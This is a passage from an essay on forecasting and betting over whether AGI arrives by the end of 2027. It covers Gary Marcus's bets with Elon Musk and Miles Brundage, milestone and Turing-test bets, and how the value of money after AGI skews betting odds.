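A 0.1% chance of AGI in the thirteen months to the end of 2027 is a less extreme forecast than 0.1% over seven years, and it is roughly the lowest figure that past failure alone supports. But a forecaster who gives it still has to assume that no recent advance in AI makes AGI more likely. On the log score, 99.9% for "no" has a better expected score than 99% only if the true chance of "no" is above 99.6%. Demonstrating such accuracy would take a record of about a thousand similar forecasts with roughly one miss, and no AI forecaster has such a record.

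### Bets against Musk

A bet makes two people who disagree accept the same wording, and the odds show something about how sure each of them is. Marcus has tried several times to get Elon Musk to accept one. By June 2022, when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, repeated the challenge, the stake had grown to half a million dollars. *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), a post on Astral Codex Ten, lists the five tasks Marcus proposed. AI would have to do at least three:

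- answer complicated questions about a new novel;
- do the same for a film;
- work as a cook in a kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from an ordinary description;
- turn any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Musk didn't respond to Marcus's offer of a bet, which Marcus would probably have lost. In 2022, Metaculus forecasters already expected Musk's side to win. A January 2025 snapshot of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030.

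Marcus would have done better with his 2024 offer to bet against Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. Marcus reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised that stake to $10 million. jessicata's review, *2025 in AI predictions*, later marked the forecast "mostly false", because AI is so much better at some things than others that the forecast is hard to judge. With $10 million at stake, the word "mostly" could have led to a long legal dispute.

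### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expects fast progress. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
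| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best people in the world | Write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The terms deal with several problems that usually spoil AGI predictions. They exclude physical tasks, and they don't allow ten completely separate systems. A task counts if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The two men choose the judges together, who can take months to decide.

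If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Risking $20,000 to win $2,000 makes sense only for someone who thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning, so the odds suggest that Brundage was very confident. They are almost no evidence of how confident Marcus was, since he could have accepted them while giving himself a 10% chance. He later added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men also promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. This makes even Brundage's odds weaker evidence of confidence than if he stood to lose the money.

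In the January 2025 snapshot, Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. The bet is still open. AI has become much better at mathematics and programming since Marcus counted at most four successes at the end of 2025, but this progress helps directly with only a few of the tasks. Even if AI completed all six tasks in the first two rows of the table, Brundage would still need two of the four hardest to win.

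Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AGI exists. AI that does 90% of the work in every office job might never write a prize-winning novel, and a commenter on the bet objected that three of the tasks come close to requiring superintelligence. The bet is a good test of Brundage's stated views, but a win for Marcus wouldn't show that AGI had failed to arrive by 31 December 2027.

### Bets on milestones and on the Turing test

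Other sceptics have bet on milestones that are easier to check than AGI. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. The list included AI scoring above 80% on every subject in the multiple-choice test MMLU, and a company using a billion dollars' worth of hardware to train one model. By February 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, put their chance of winning at 8%. AGI didn't arrive by the start of 2026, so people could correctly predict that and still expect to lose a bet on the steps towards it.

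Bets on official statistics avoid arguments about what counts as AGI. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or high unemployment, and proposed a bet on whether US unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027. Anyone could settle that by looking up one number. But a company could build AGI in November 2027 without affecting the year's average.

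In the best-known older bet, Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor could lose even if AGI has not arrived by then. People also disagree about what passing means, so a bet on the test needs detailed rules. In the comments on Bouchard's post, Byrnes argued that with modest effort, a researcher could already get AI through any version that Turing might have had in mind. Bouchard wanted a test with no limit on time or questions, including visual puzzles on which the best AI of 2025 scored below 30%.

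### Money after AGI

Unlike bets on exam scores, bets on AGI itself can make a believer look more doubtful than he is. Suppose Ben gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance and Clara gives it 1%. Ben collects only if AGI arrives, and by then money may be worth much less to him because AI has made most things cheap or caused a disaster. If he expects a dollar after AGI to be worth a tenth of a dollar today, he should demand odds of at least 10 to 1. An outsider who saw those odds would think he gave AGI about a 9% chance. Clara collects only if AGI hasn't arrived and money still has its normal value, so her odds need no such correction.

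Market prices can be too low for the same reason. Rocket Drew, a reporter at The Information, writes that companies are trying to stop their employees from using confidential information on prediction markets, so some traders may know a lot about AI that the public doesn't. But even a trader with perfect information would pay less for a contract on AGI if the winnings might be worthless. Prices could also be too high, since someone who expects savings to matter more once AI does most of the work would pay extra.

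Clara can solve Ben's problem by paying him $1,000 now. He keeps it if AGI arrives by the deadline, and otherwise he pays her $1,500. Ben can spend the $1,000 while it still has its normal value. He expects to repay $750 on average, while Clara expects to get back $1,485, so both think they have a good deal. Ignoring interest, any repayment between about $1,010 and $2,000 would suit them both. Ben's upper limit of $2,000 correctly reveals that he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline.

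Clara then has to trust Ben to pay. Someone who expects AGI within thirteen months might spend the $1,000 and his savings, and have nothing left if it doesn't come. If Clara thinks there is a one in five chance that he won't be able to repay her, she should ask for at least $1,263.
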